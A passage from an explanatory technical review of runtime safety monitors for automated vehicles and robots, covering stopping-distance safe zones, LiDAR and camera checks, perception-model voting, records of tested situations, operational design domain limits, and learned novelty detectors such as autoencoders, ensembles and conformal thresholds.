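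Each new requirement produces new code that someone has to install on the aircraft, which is difficult in practice because operators normally change only the settings between flights. Dutle and colleagues suggested preparing common monitors in advance, leaving numbers for the operator to fill in before take-off. The translation from FRETISH to logic could also contain errors. The team had tested it systematically on traces up to a certain length and was working towards a proof that it was correct.

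The example monitor reports a violation only after the aircraft has come too close. ICAROUS has separate conflict detectors that predict such encounters and can suggest a manoeuvre, so the monitor mainly checks whether avoidance has worked. If the requirement were not to collide with anything, an alarm at the moment of violation would come too late to be useful.

### The space a vehicle needs to stop

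The delivery van in the VanAssist project was required not to collide with static obstacles. The monitor described by Aniculaesei and colleagues in 2023 checks whether the safe zone, the area the van needs for stopping, is free. This condition fails before a collision occurs.

Its length depends mainly on the stopping distance. If a vehicle travels at speed *v*, the brakes take effect after a delay *t*, and it then slows at a constant rate *a*, it stops after

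*d* = *vt* + *v*² / (2*a*).

The textbook formula for stopping distance adds the distance travelled during the delay to the braking distance. With an assumed delay of 0.5 seconds and deceleration of 5 metres per second squared, a vehicle travelling at 5 km/h (1.39 metres per second) covers 0.69 metres during the delay and 0.19 while braking, about 0.9 metres in all. At 20 km/h, it covers 2.78 and 3.09 metres, about 5.9 in all. Four times the speed requires more than six times the distance because the braking distance grows with the square of the speed. The Clausthal group's own algorithm goes back to a 2020 paper by Grieser and others, and Helsch and others refined it in 2022 for VanAssist.

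The calculated zone is accurate only if the assumed deceleration is. If a wet or icy road halves the deceleration, the vehicle needs about 9 metres to stop from 20 km/h, and a zone calculated for a dry road is 3 metres too short. Aniculaesei and colleagues list only speed and steering angle as inputs, so their monitor presumably uses a fixed deceleration, which would have to suit the worst surface the van may drive on.

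The zone curves with the steering angle. A van with 2.7 metres between its axles and its front wheels turned by 20 degrees (assumed values again) follows a circle with a radius of about 7.4 metres. If it stops after 5.9 metres, it ends up about 2.2 metres to the side of its original straight-line path. A straight zone would cover the wrong ground and could set off an alarm for a parked car that the van was already steering around.

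The *clear zone* is the area calculated from the vehicle's motion. The *focus zone* adds a constant margin around it, so if the focus zone is free of obstacles, the clear zone is too. The monitor requires a free focus zone during fully autonomous driving, but only a free clear zone in a restricted mode with a lower speed. A constant margin gives less protection as speed rises and the clear zone lengthens. An extra metre more than doubles a 0.9-metre zone but lengthens a 5.9-metre zone by only 17%.

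The requirement and the calculation cover only static obstacles. In the example at 20 km/h, the vehicle takes about 1.6 seconds to stop. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second covers more than 2 metres in that time, so they can step into the vehicle's path from well outside the zone. A monitor for busy streets would have to widen the zone or predict how people will move.

### How many laser points make an obstacle

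The monitor uses LiDAR to check whether the zone is free. LiDAR is a laser scanner that measures the distance to whatever its beams hit. Each reflection gives a point in space, and software can easily determine whether that point lies inside the zone. It is harder to decide how many points amount to an obstacle.

If a single point were enough to trigger braking, the van would brake for "ghost points", false readings where there is no object. Aslam and colleagues report that the 2022 version dealt with these by grouping neighbouring points into clusters and using a height cutoff to separate relevant points from the background. Both filters involve a compromise. For instance, a cutoff at 30 centimetres would reliably remove the road surface, but it would also remove most of a person lying on the road.

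The number of points from an object also falls quickly with distance. A scanner whose beams are 0.2 degrees apart horizontally and 2 degrees apart vertically will hit a box half a metre wide and high with about 80 beams at 5 metres, but only about 5 beams at 20 metres. A monitor that requires 10 points will therefore detect the box at 5 metres and miss it at 20. This causes no trouble at walking pace, when the safe zone is only a metre or so long, but under the braking assumptions above, a vehicle travelling at about 43 km/h needs a safe zone of 20 metres. A fast vehicle therefore has to recognise obstacles from very few points, so the threshold should probably fall with distance, although this lets in more ghost points.

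The main advantage of this check is that it does not depend on the driving software's list of objects. A laser point inside the zone counts whether or not a learned model has recognised an object there.

### Is the camera image usable?

VanAssist's other requirement was that the driving system operate only while the camera's image data is valid. The monitor measures each image's sharpness and classifies the image as invalid if its sharpness falls below a threshold.

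Aniculaesei and colleagues do not specify the measure in their 2023 paper. Common measures compare the brightness of neighbouring pixels. For example, a row of four pixels crossing the edge of a white van might have brightness values of 10, 10, 200 and 200, so the largest step between neighbours is 190. If the lens is out of focus, the values might be 10, 70, 140 and 200, and the largest step is only 70. Over a whole image, many large steps indicate sharp edges, and their absence suggests blur, fog or dirt on the lens.

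A low edge count may also mean that the scene has little detail. A working camera pointed at a blank wall or a field of snow produces few edges, so a fixed threshold may reject its images. Accepting a bad image is more dangerous. A frozen camera can keep delivering the same sharp picture while the street changes in front of it, and a splash of mud may hide a child at the edge of an otherwise sharp image. The check takes little computation and is useful for detecting general blur, but "valid" here means little more than "in focus", and the software may still misinterpret a valid image.

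### Comparing perception models

The function monitor that Aslam and colleagues presented in 2026 compares the outputs of several learned models, because engineers cannot state the correct interpretation of an image as a formula. Each model produces an object list, which contains the class, position and orientation of everything the model detected.

The monitor considers only objects inside the safe zone, which no longer has to be empty for this check. The zone also limits the comparison to an area that both sensors can cover, since a LiDAR often has a longer range and a wider field of view than a camera. The monitor matches objects across the lists and compares their class, their distance and the size of the box that each model draws around them. If any difference exceeds the threshold set for it in the hazard analysis, the monitor raises a flag.

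According to Aslam and colleagues, a majority of the models must confirm each object in the zone before later software may use it. The test car had two models, so it could detect a conflict but not determine which model was wrong. In one staged test, the camera model classified a car poster on a box as a truck, while the LiDAR model assigned no vehicle class to it. Neither model's object list described the scene well, because there was a box in the road but no truck.

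A third model would produce a majority, but the majority could be wrong. Suppose the LiDAR model detects a child and two camera models miss her. The monitor would flag the disagreement, but a voter using majority rule could then exclude the only model that was right. For avoiding obstacles, treating the space as occupied if any model reports something there would be safer, but it would cause more false alarms. If each model reports a non-existent obstacle in 1% of scenes, independently of the others, at least one of the three will do so in about 3% of scenes, whereas a majority will do so in about 0.03%.

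All such calculations are weakened by the assumption that the models fail independently. If each of three models misses 1% of obstacles and the misses are independent, a majority misses an obstacle about once in 3,400 cases. If instead half of each model's misses come from a shared cause, such as training data without people lying down, all three fail together in 0.5% of cases. The majority then misses about one obstacle in 200, which is only half the miss rate of a single model. Acting on a report from any one model hardly helps, because in the shared failures no model reports the obstacle. The monitor doesn't flag these failures either, because the three models' lists match.

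Using different sensors reduces this risk for some errors. A printed image of a car can fool a camera model, but a LiDAR measures its flat shape. Different sensors help less when several models share the same gaps in their training data. Aslam and colleagues acknowledge that redundancy alone does not show which model describes the surroundings correctly.

The driving software and its monitor can have related weaknesses too. *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* reports a simulation in which a learned controller drove a car and a separate monitor could trigger emergency action. Further training of the controller could make the monitor less effective, and in some cases the controller became safer while the car as a whole became less safe. For example, suppose the controller makes 100 dangerous errors over some distance and the monitor catches 90, leaving 10. After more training, the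 controller makes only 40 errors over the same distance, but they are subtler and the monitor catches only 25, leaving 15. Engineers therefore have to measure the monitor's success rate again after updating the driving software.

### Gaps in the requirements and in the sensors

Mauritz argues that a correctly built monitor should never miss a violation of the requirements it contains. As a partial safeguard against gaps in the requirements themselves, he lets engineers add an "out of range" value to each category in the abstract situation. If the perception software reports an object that fits none of the known types, the monitor can record this value, showing that the specification has a gap. This might help with the tyre rolling along the left lane, but only if the perception software reports the tyre.

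Measurement errors can also make the monitor's result wrong. Suppose the radar reports a closing speed of 4.8 metres per second when the true value is 5.3. The lane-change rule appears to hold, with a margin of 0.2, although the car is breaking it. If engineers know that the radar can be wrong by up to 0.5, they can set the monitor to accept a lane change only when the margin is at least 0.5. This works for small errors with a known limit, but not when the radar fails to detect the other car.

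Mauritz does not monitor the sensors or the first stages of their processing, and leaves other methods to verify them. The safe-zone check in VanAssist bypasses more of the perception software by using LiDAR points directly, but it still depends on the LiDAR. If dirt covers the scanner and it returns no points, the zone looks the same as on an empty road. A monitor could guard against this by checking for a minimum number of reflections from the road surface. The two VanAssist requirements cover the validity of camera data but not of LiDAR data, even though the collision check depends on the LiDAR.

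## How can a record of tested situations show that the present one is new?

A monitor that compared raw measurements from a motorway with those from past tests would never find a match, because some vehicle would always be a few centimetres from where it was in the test. In Mauritz's design, the quantitative monitor therefore counts two moments as the same situation if their abstract descriptions are identical.

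For the lane-change assistant, the description starts with a grid covering the car's own lane and the lanes on either side, each divided into parts ahead of, beside and behind the car. The car fills the middle cell, which leaves eight (Mauritz counts seven). For every other vehicle, the software determines which cell it is in, whether its distance is sufficient, and whether its relative speed is above or below a limit taken from the requirements. The software adds a few facts about each lane, such as whether the markings allow crossing and whether there is a ramp, and a few about the car itself.

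The description also needs a canonical form (one standard way of writing it down), which Rausch and colleagues make explicit in their version of the monitor. Without one, the monitor could classify a tested scene as new just because the sensors listed the lorry before the car.

In simulation, the monitor stores each description once, in a readable file for that test, and on the road it looks for an exact match.

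### A record with 162 possible entries

A reduced version of this scheme, with only four cells, shows how the lookup works. The cells are the car's own lane ahead and the left lane ahead, beside and behind. Each cell is empty, holds a slower vehicle or holds a faster one, which gives 3⁴ = 81 combinations, or 162 with two road types. Suppose the assistant has passed four tests and then meets two new scenes.

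| | Lanes | Ahead | Left, ahead | Left, beside | Left, behind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test 1 | 2 | slower | empty | empty | empty |
| Test 2 | 2 | slower | empty | empty | faster |
| Test 3 | 2 | slower | slower | empty | empty |
| Test 4 | 3 | slower | empty | empty | empty |
| Scene A | 2 | slower | empty | empty | faster |
| Scene B | 3 | slower | empty | empty | faster |

The tests cover 4 of the 162 combinations, or about 2.5%. Scene A matches test 2, so the monitor reports it as tested. Scene B has the same traffic on a three-lane road and matches no test, so the monitor reports it as new, even though the tests included a three-lane road and a fast car approaching from behind. This report is useful if the third lane makes a difference, for example because another vehicle could move in from the far side. Otherwise, it is a false alarm.

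### How much detail to keep

Suppose the car behind was closing at 2 metres per second in test 2 and is closing at 7 in scene A. The assistant's requirements forbid a move to the left when the closing speed is above 5, so the two moments call for different behaviour. But they share a row in the table, so scene A would be counted as tested when it wasn't.

Splitting "faster" into two bands at 5 metres per second solves this and raises the number of combinations to 4⁴ × 2 = 512. If the description also includes whether each vehicle is near or far, each cell has seven possible states and there are 4,802 combinations. Using all eight cells raises the total to about 11.5 million. Many of these could never occur on a road, but the four tests cover almost none of the rest, and nearly every moment of a real drive would be new.

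Mauritz limits the detail by keeping only the distinctions that some requirement uses. This sensible rule produces descriptions that engineers can read, but they omit the exact speeds that the assistant's planner uses. A test with a car closing at 6 metres per second gets the same description as a situation with one closing at 30, although the test is weak evidence about the faster case. The data structure also has no field for the type of vehicle, the weather or the light, so a motorcycle in fog can match a lorry in sunshine. Even this coarse scheme allows, in theory, about 1.8 million combinations of lane and own-car attributes, without counting other vehicles.

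Each description also covers a single instant, so a car holding its lane may look identical to one about to swerve out of it. Mauritz leaves properties that extend over time to future work.

### Six minutes on the A2

The evaluation used an industrial highway pilot that contained the lane-change assistant. A project partner had written 24 test cases from the requirements. These totaled almost 15 minutes of simulated driving and yielded the 77 known situations.

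According to some passages of the thesis, that record came from the 22 tests that engineers judged successful, but the evaluation chapter lists 16 tests, chosen because the qualitative monitor had passed them. These include the two tests that the engineers judged unsuccessful. The record was also incomplete because the logging software was too slow to save every situation. Counted test by test, the 16 tests produced 195 situations, and the software saved 166 of them, so some situations that later counted as untested may have occurred in a test.

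Not every violation in these simulations indicated a dangerous assistant. Of the eight tests that the qualitative monitor marked as failed, Mauritz attributes three to real faults during lane changes. Three others failed because the monitor received too little data about ramps, and two because the assistant treated unknown lane markings as absent while the monitor treated them as forbidding a crossing.

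Mauritz then ran both monitors on four simulated drives with random traffic and on recordings that a partner had made in a prototype car on two German motorways. Mauritz replayed the sensor data through the same version of the pilot, so its decisions could no longer affect the car.

| Drive | Duration | All situations | Distinct | Tested | Untested, acceptable | Untested, violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
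| Simulated track I, run 1 | 10:37 | 18,419 | 567 | 14.92% | 85.07% | 0.01% |
| Simulated track I, run 2 | 10:30 | 18,484 | 624 | 12.19% | 87.81% | 0.00% |
| Simulated track II, run 1 | 10:48 | 18,679 | 488 | 15.58% | 82.25% | 2.17% |
| Simulated track II, run 2 | 10:38 | 17,879 | 518 | 16.74% | 82.63% | 0.63% |
| A2 | 5:53 | 7,078 | 1,078 | 0.68% | 96.62% | 2.70% |
| A39 | 6:34 | 7,885 | 974 | 1.57% | 96.45% | 1.98% |

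In his text, Mauritz applies these percentages to the distinct situations, which gives the 1,071 untested situations and 29 violations on the A2 cited earlier. This is probably a mistake, because the first simulated run has a violation rate of 0.01%, while a single violation among its 567 distinct situations would be 0.18%. The percentages fit the full counts, which on the road amount to about 20 snapshots a second. They therefore show roughly how much of the driving time each verdict took up, but the true numbers of distinct untested situations and violations remain unknown. On the A2, the car spent about 2.4 of 353 seconds in situations that the tests had covered.

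Simulation overestimated coverage. The record covered 12 to 17% of a drive in simulated random traffic, but less than 2% on the road. The A2 produced about three new situations per second, whereas the simulated tracks produced fewer than one. Mauritz attributes this to the simplicity of the tests, in which engineers placed only the vehicles needed to provoke a given manoeuvre. All the tests also used two-lane roads, which helps to explain why coverage was lower on the three-lane A2 than on the two-lane A39. Sensor noise may also have contributed. The simulator supplied exact positions, but on the road a small measurement error can put a vehicle in the wrong category, so that a tested situation is counted as new. The violation rates were closer, at up to 2.2% in simulation and 2.0 to 2.7% on the road.

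No violation occurred in a tested situation on any of the six drives. Mauritz takes this as a sign that the abstraction is adequate, because one that grouped safe and unsafe cases together should eventually produce such a violation. The simulated drives contain more than six minutes of tested situations, but the real drives on the A2 and A39 together contain less than nine seconds, so the result is only weak evidence about real traffic.

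Mauritz later modelled seven tests on the A2 recording, each with about ten other vehicles, which enlarged the record to 369 situations. The resulting coverage of the A2 drive was 10.37%, which probably overstates how well the method works, because he measured it on the same drive that the tests were modelled on. The A39 would have been a fairer trial, but he gives no new figure for it. The assistant also behaved incorrectly in three of the seven tests. Mauritz kept the situations from those three because he had so few tests, although his own rule allows only passed tests into the record.

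Mauritz notes that new situations appeared more slowly as each drive went on, and suggests that tests could eventually cover a satisfactory share of motorway driving. He expects city streets to keep producing new situations. His suggestion about motorways may be true, but six-minute recordings are weak evidence for it.

### Declared limits in place of tested cases

A monitor for the operational design domain (ODD) compares present conditions with declared limits, so it needs no record of tests. Because it checks each attribute separately, 20 attributes require only 20 comparisons, however many combinations are possible. But it accepts any combination inside the limits, even one that nobody has tested.

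The comparison requires an ODD that software can read. In *Formalizing Operational Design Domains with the Pkl Language*, Skoglund, Warg and colleagues (2025) wrote one in Pkl, a configuration language from Apple. Their template accepts lane widths only between 2.7 and 3.2 metres. An example based on the template specifies Sweden as the region, traffic on the right, clear lane markings, lanes of 2.8 metres and a speed limit of 15. A single command converts the example to JSON, a common data format. Anything the file does not list is outside the ODD.

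A monitor would need more information than such a file contains. The printed example does not specify whether 2.8 metres is a minimum, and it gives no unit for the speed limit of 15. If the unit is metres per second, the limit is 54 km/h, and a monitor that read it as 15 km/h would judge the car to be outside its ODD on most streets.

Existing standards only partly fill this gap. ISO's *Road Vehicles — Test scenarios for automated driving systems* (2023) supplies the list of attributes that Skoglund and colleagues used, but explicitly excludes requirements for monitoring them. The standards organisation ASAM (2025) published OpenODD, a format that can describe both the ODD and the "current operational domain" (the conditions around the vehicle now). If both descriptions use the same terms, software can compare them attribute by attribute.

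Numerical limits have another advantage over a lookup, because a monitor can detect when a car is approaching a limit. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) describes approaches that use this to restrict the vehicle's functions before its performance becomes unsafe. In Mauritz's record, a situation is either present or absent, so the monitor cannot report that the car is close to leaving tested conditions.

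Comparing the present conditions with the permitted ones is easier than classifying them correctly. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) examines the safety argument for automated trucks that drive between freight hubs. To claim that a truck will detect an ODD exit, its maker must show that the truck does both steps correctly. The paper gives the rate at which the truck fails to detect snowfall as an example of a figure to track in service. If the ODD permits only light snow and the truck classifies heavy snow as light, it will conclude that it is still inside its ODD even if it makes the comparison correctly.

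The declared limits can also be wrong for a learned component. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), which deals with aircraft that land by camera, points out that the limits of a system's ODD do not always match those of the training data for its learned components. For instance, an ODD might permit landings in haze even though very few of the training images show haze.

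### Coverage figures since 2025

More recent work has measured coverage on far more scenes than Mauritz had, though mostly offline. The results depend heavily on what the researchers count.

*Safety-Centered Scenario Generation for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports 100% coverage for each of five parameters after more than 1,000 simulated scenarios. The parameters are the car's speed (7 bins), the speed of a pedestrian or cyclist (5), the angle of approach (8), the initial distance (9) and the time of appearance (6). Full coverage here means that every bin occurred at least once, which nine well-chosen scenarios could achieve. The bins form 15,120 combinations, of which 1,000 scenarios can cover at most about 7%. In Scene B, likewise, each value had occurred in some test but the combination had not. The paper also proposes a weighted measure for important combinations.

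*A Graph-based Framework for Coverage Analysis in Autonomous Driving* (Mühlenstädt and Bause, 2026) counts patterns of traffic. It turns each scene into a graph whose points are road users and whose lines are relations such as "follows" or "drives in the opposite direction". Software then searches the graph for 18 hand-made patterns, such as a vehicle that leaves its lane and reveals another one ahead. Because the software looks for a pattern inside a larger scene, an extra car in the distance does not make the scene new, as it could under Mauritz's test for equality, even though that car may matter.

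They applied this to 17,000 real scenes from six American cities and 2,050 scenes from the CARLA simulator. The patterns covered 62% of the road users in the graphs. The lane-leaving pattern at an intersection appeared in 8.2% of the real scenes and 0.3% of the simulated ones. The pattern combining following and overtaking appeared in 15.2% of the real scenes and 1.8% of the simulated ones. This agrees with Mauritz's finding that simulated traffic is too simple, although the cause may be the script that generated the traffic more than the simulator.

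Nobody has established how much coverage is enough. *In the Driver's Seat* (2026) examined testing at several companies. Practitioners described ways to keep adding scenarios from road data and generators, but none reported an established method for deciding when to stop.

### A readable verdict on a perceived scene

The strongest argument for a lookup is that people can check it. When the monitor reports scene B as new, an engineer can see that the record lacks the combination of three lanes and a fast car behind, and can write a test for it. An auditor can read the whole record and ask why it contains no ramps.

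However, the lookup depends on what the car detects. If its sensors miss the fast car in scene B, the scene's description will match that of test 4, and neither monitor will raise an alarm when the assistant pulls out.

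## How can a learned model flag unfamiliar sensor data?

A monitor can avoid this dependence by examining the sensor data before other software turns it into a list of vehicles. Raw images never exactly match a record of tests, so researchers instead train a second model on the kind of images used to develop the driving software. For each new image, this model computes a score that should be low if the image resembles the training images and high otherwise.

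### Compress, rebuild, compare

An autoencoder is a neural network that learns to reproduce its input, such as an image. Copying would be trivial if every layer were as wide as the image, so designers put a narrow layer, the bottleneck, in the middle. The first half of the network (the encoder) compresses the image into the few numbers that fit through the bottleneck, and the second half (the decoder) rebuilds the image from them. Training adjusts both halves to make the rebuilt images as close as possible to the originals. The bottleneck has room only for patterns that many training images share, so the network should rebuild images with other patterns poorly.

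The usual measure of how badly it does is the mean squared error,

MSE = (1/*n*) Σ (*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ)²,

where *n* is the number of pixels, *x*ᵢ is the brightness of pixel *i* in the original and *y*ᵢ is its brightness in the rebuilt image.

Suppose a camera has four pixels, two above and two below, and each records brightness from 0 (black) to 1 (white). In every training image, the upper two pixels are about equally bright, and so are the lower two. An autoencoder with two numbers in its bottleneck could learn to store the average of each pair and output that average for both pixels.

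- The image (0.9, 0.8, 0.1, 0.2) becomes 0.85 and 0.15, and the decoder returns (0.85, 0.85, 0.15, 0.15). Every pixel is off by 0.05, so the error is 0.0025.
- The image (0.9, 0.1, 0.8, 0.2) becomes 0.5 and 0.5, and the decoder returns four grey pixels. The differences are 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, so the error is 0.125.

To set a threshold, engineers calculate the error for every training image and take the 99th percentile, the value that 99% of these errors do not exceed. If the threshold is 0.01, the monitor accepts the first image and flags the second.

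Now suppose every training image was bright above and dark below, like sky over a road. The upside-down image (0.1, 0.1, 0.9, 0.9) is new, but the network rebuilds it with zero error. This is because the network has learned a way of compressing images that also works for some images unlike any it was trained on.

### Three missing digits

Rausch and colleagues demonstrated this weakness in 2021 with MNIST, a standard set of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwritten digits. They first repeated an earlier experiment by Richter and others, in which an autoencoder trained on digits had to tell 100 digits from 100 letters. The autoencoder classified all 200 correctly. They then trained an autoencoder on 30,000 images that excluded the digits 2, 3 and 5, and tested it on 100 images of the seven included digits, 100 of the three excluded digits and 100 of letters.

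The plain autoencoder, with three inner layers of 50 neurons each, failed to flag 83 of the 100 unknown digits. It did well on letters, which look quite different from digits. But a 3 has much the same curves as an 8 or a 9, so a network that can rebuild those can also rebuild a 3.

For comparison, they trained an ordinary classifier on the seven digits and counted an image as novel if the classifier gave no digit a probability above 99%. This method had the opposite weakness, missing only 14 unknown digits but 69 letters.

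Their first improvement was to size the layers by the number of classes. If *n* is the number of known classes, the middle layer should have between log₂ *n*, rounded up, and *n* neurons. For seven classes, that means three to seven. Three on-off switches have eight combinations, enough to give each of seven classes its own code, while seven neurons allow one per class. Fifty neurons leave room for details of the strokes that have nothing to do with which digit it is. (A neuron can take values between on and off, so this is a guideline more than a strict limit on what it can store.)

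Reducing only the middle layer to seven neurons helped, but the resulting network still missed more unknown digits than the classifier. Two further rules set the number of layers and how quickly they narrow. The best network had inner layers of 512, 128, 7, 128 and 512 neurons and missed 8 unknown digits. Rausch and colleagues found this layout by testing networks on the same task, so this count may be somewhat too low.

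This network also flagged 8 of the 100 known digits, although a 99th-percentile threshold flags only 1% of the training images. Networks usually rebuild the images they were trained on a little better than other images of the same kind, so a threshold based on training errors tends to be too low. Engineers can avoid this by basing the threshold on errors from familiar images kept out of training.

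The remaining misses have to do with the error measure. Closing the two gaps on the left of a 3 turns it into an 8 but changes only a small share of the 784 pixels. Mean squared error weights all pixels equally, although those few determine which digit it is. Rausch and colleagues give a traffic example with two similar pictures of pedestrians near a crossing, one in which the car has to stop and one in which it may drive on.

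Their last version therefore gives both the original and the rebuilt image to the digit classifier and flags the input if the two labels differ. This method missed none of the unknown digits or letters, but it also flagged 20 of the 100 known digits. Rausch and colleagues accept these false alarms because they consider misses more dangerous. Zero misses in 100 test images is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 3%. The method would miss an unknown digit if the classifier gave both images the same wrong label.

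### From digits to roads

Mosin, Staron and colleagues (2022), in *Comparing autoencoder-based approaches for anomaly detection in highway driving scenario images*, tested autoencoders at Volvo and Chalmers University of Technology. They trained the networks on images of empty highways, so any vehicle counted as an anomaly. They compared the reconstruction error with a score based on the bottleneck values. To compute the second score, a separate algorithm (a one-class support vector machine) draws a boundary around the bottleneck values of the training images and measures where a new image's values lie relative to it.

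AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen anomalous image gets a higher score than a randomly chosen normal one. A perfect detector has an AUROC of 1, and guessing gives 0.5. On images from a simple simulator, the reconstruction error had an AUROC of 0.976 and the bottleneck score 0.954. But with the threshold low enough to catch all 31 images with vehicles, the reconstruction error flagged 61% of the empty roads and the bottleneck score only 13%. At a slightly higher threshold, the reconstruction error caught 30 of the 31 vehicle images and flagged 5% of the empty roads. The AUROC does not show that most of the false alarms came from lowering the threshold to catch one hard image.

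Colour explains part of these results, because the reconstruction error was partly detecting yellow paint. When the researchers repainted one yellow car grey, its reconstruction score fell from 0.25 to 0.10, while its bottleneck score barely changed. With all images in greyscale, the AUROC fell to about 0.7 for the reconstruction error and about 0.87 for the bottleneck score.

On images from CARLA, a more realistic simulator, the ranking reversed. A larger network reached an AUROC of 0.993 with the reconstruction error but only 0.678 with the bottleneck score. It used skip connections, which are shortcuts that carry detail past the bottleneck. Without them, the AUROC of the reconstruction error dropped to 0.332, meaning that the network usually rebuilt roads with vehicles better than empty ones. This is surprising because the shortcuts could also have helped the network copy the vehicles,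 making them harder to detect. The best design for one set of images apparently does not reliably predict the best design for another.

A pilot study on real photographs gave scores of 0.613 and 0.471, close to guessing, perhaps partly because it used only 266 training images. Real scenes also contain many details that are hard to reconstruct, such as the edges of trees. If a motorcyclist fills 1% of an image and has a squared error of 0.05 per pixel, while the rest has 0.002, the image's average error is about 0.0025. An ordinary leafy road with an average error of 0.003 would score higher.

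Adversarial training can produce sharper reconstructions. It adds a second network, the discriminator, that learns to tell real images from rebuilt ones, while the autoencoder learns to make them indistinguishable. This works well on digits. Asad, Ullah and colleagues, in *Beyond the Known* (2024), report F1 scores from 0.989, when 10% of the test images were novel, to 0.972, when half were. (F1 combines misses and false alarms into one figure, with 1 as the best.)

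It worked much less well on streets. Habib, Cho and colleagues (2023), in *Towards exploring adversarial learning for anomaly detection in complex driving scenes*, tested an adversarial method called GANomaly at Clausthal. It encodes the image, rebuilds it, and encodes the rebuilt version again. If *G* is the network that rebuilds the image, and *E*₁ and *E*₂ are the two encoders, the score is

*A*(*x*) = ‖*E*₁(*x*) − *E*₂(*G*(*x*))‖,

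the distance between the two codes. In theory, an unfamiliar object disappears in the rebuilding, so the codes differ.

In one experiment, the anomaly detector GANomaly was trained on 6,239 real American street scenes from Berkeley DeepDrive, none of them labelled as containing a rider, motorcycle, bicycle or train. The test set had 902 images without these objects and 957 with them. With one version of the anomaly score, GANomaly missed 448 of the 957 novel images and flagged 442 of the 902 normal ones, which is hardly better than chance. Another version, which used the same encoder twice, produced few false alarms but missed 954 of the 957 novel images.

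The network had rebuilt the motorcycles as cleanly as everything else. This kind of detector works only if the network fails to reconstruct unfamiliar objects, and a network that can rebuild a whole street from its parts may also be able to rebuild a motorcycle. The labels were also a problem, because some of the "novel" objects were tiny or not visible. Habib and colleagues also report an accuracy of 96.3%, but only after rescaling the normal and novel images separately, which requires knowing beforehand which is which. They conclude that the method failed on driving scenes.

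Aslam and colleagues still name autoencoders and GANomaly as methods for the 2026 anomaly monitor. The monitor's vehicle test was qualitative and produced no error rates.

### Distance from what is familiar

The bottleneck score is one example of a broader method that leaves out the rebuilding. Each layer of a network turns an image into a list of numbers called features, which often describe shapes and parts better than pixels do. A monitor can store the features of the training images and measure the distance from a new image to the nearest of them:

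*d*(*x*) = minᵢ ‖*f*(*x*) − *f*(*x*ᵢ)‖,

where *f*(*x*) is the feature list of the new image and *f*(*x*ᵢ) that of training image *i*.

Plain distance treats all features alike, although some vary much more than others. The Mahalanobis distance corrects for this by using the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of the training features:

*D*(*x*)² = (*f*(*x*) − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*f*(*x*) − μ).

Suppose one feature has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5, and a second, unrelated feature has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 5. An image with the values 4 and 12 is 2 above the mean on both. That is four standard deviations for the first feature but only 0.4 for the second, so *D* = √(16 + 0.16), or about 4.0. Nearly all of the distance comes from the first feature. Σ also accounts for features that vary together.

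The local outlier factor, another common method, compares the density of data around a new point with the density around its neighbours. Asad and colleagues reported that, in tests on images of digits, its F1 score was 0.92 when 10% of the images were novel but only 0.55 when half were.

All these distances depend on the features. If engineers train a network only to separate cars from people, it may give a deer almost the same features as a person, because nothing in the training required it to tell deer from people.

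A monitor can also measure distances for objects instead of whole images. The monitor in *Robot-WATCHDOG* (Rolland, Mayran de Chamisso and Mouret, 2026) tracks a robot's gripper and the objects on its table. For each one, it measures how far the path is from the nearest path in a set of successful demonstrations, then expresses this distance in standard deviations from the usual value. In an invented example, a cup that is normally 1 centimetre from the nearest demonstrated path, with a standard deviation of 0.5 centimetres, scores 6 when it is 4 centimetres away. The monitor adds up the scores, giving recent moments more weight, and adds a penalty if objects do not move together in the usual way.

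This method suits robots that pick up the wrong item or put the right one in the wrong place. Such errors barely change the camera image, and the arm may move normally. Rolland and colleagues measured performance with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 for perfect detection and 0 for guessing. Their method, with a threshold set only from successful demonstrations, scored 0.68 on four tasks from a public benchmark and 0.64 on two new ones. The best competing methods, including an autoencoder and other image-based detectors, scored 0.22 and 0.33. But the monitor has to recognise and follow each object, so the researchers left out benchmark tasks with fluids or soft materials.

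### Disagreement among copies

An ensemble consists of several networks that engineers train for the same task from different random starting points. On familiar images, their answers should be similar because the training data determines them. On unfamiliar images, the training data leaves more freedom and the answers may diverge. If network *m* of *M* gives the probability *p*ₘ and the average is *p̄*, the disagreement is the variance

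*V* = (1/*M*) Σ (*p*ₘ − *p̄*)².

Suppose five networks estimate the probability that a shape is a pedestrian. If their outputs are 0.95, 0.93, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.95, the variance is 0.0001. If their outputs are 0.9, 0.2, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.1, it is about 0.10, a thousand times as large. The average in the second case is 0.52, which a single network might also output for a blurry but familiar shape. The variance across an ensemble can distinguish the two cases, but running five networks takes about five times the computing power.

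The function monitor also compares models, but its models use different sensors. The networks in an ensemble may share a sensor, design and training data, which makes them even more likely to be wrong together. Huang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Detection for Surgical Robot Imitation Policies via Flow-Matching World Modeling*, call an ensemble's disagreement only an indirect signal of failure. They point out that a robot's planned actions can look consistent while its instrument does something else.

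### Turning a score into an alarm

Each of these methods produces a number, and somebody has to decide which numbers should trigger an alarm. Conformal prediction offers a procedure with a guarantee. Engineers collect *N* examples of normal operation that they did not use for training, and calculate their scores. For a new score *s*, the conformal *p*-value is

*p* = (1 + the number of the *N* scores that are at least *s*) / (*N* + 1).

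If 2 of 99 normal examples score at least as high as the new one, *p* = 3/100 = 0.03. A monitor that raises an alarm whenever *p* is 0.05 or less will flag at most 5% of new normal examples on average. The procedure works with any score, whether from an autoencoder, a distance or an ensemble.

A robot or car produces many scores in one run, so a 5% chance of a false alarm at every moment would be too high. Huang and colleagues therefore take only the highest score from each of *N* successful runs, sort these scores from low to high, and set the threshold at the score in position ⌈(*N* + 1)(1 − α)⌉. Here α is the accepted probability of a false alarm anywhere in a run. With 99 runs and α = 0.05, the threshold is the 95th score. The smallest possible α is 1/(*N* + 1), so a limit of 1% per run requires at least 99 successful runs. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies*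 (2025) describes using the highest score as simple but conservative.

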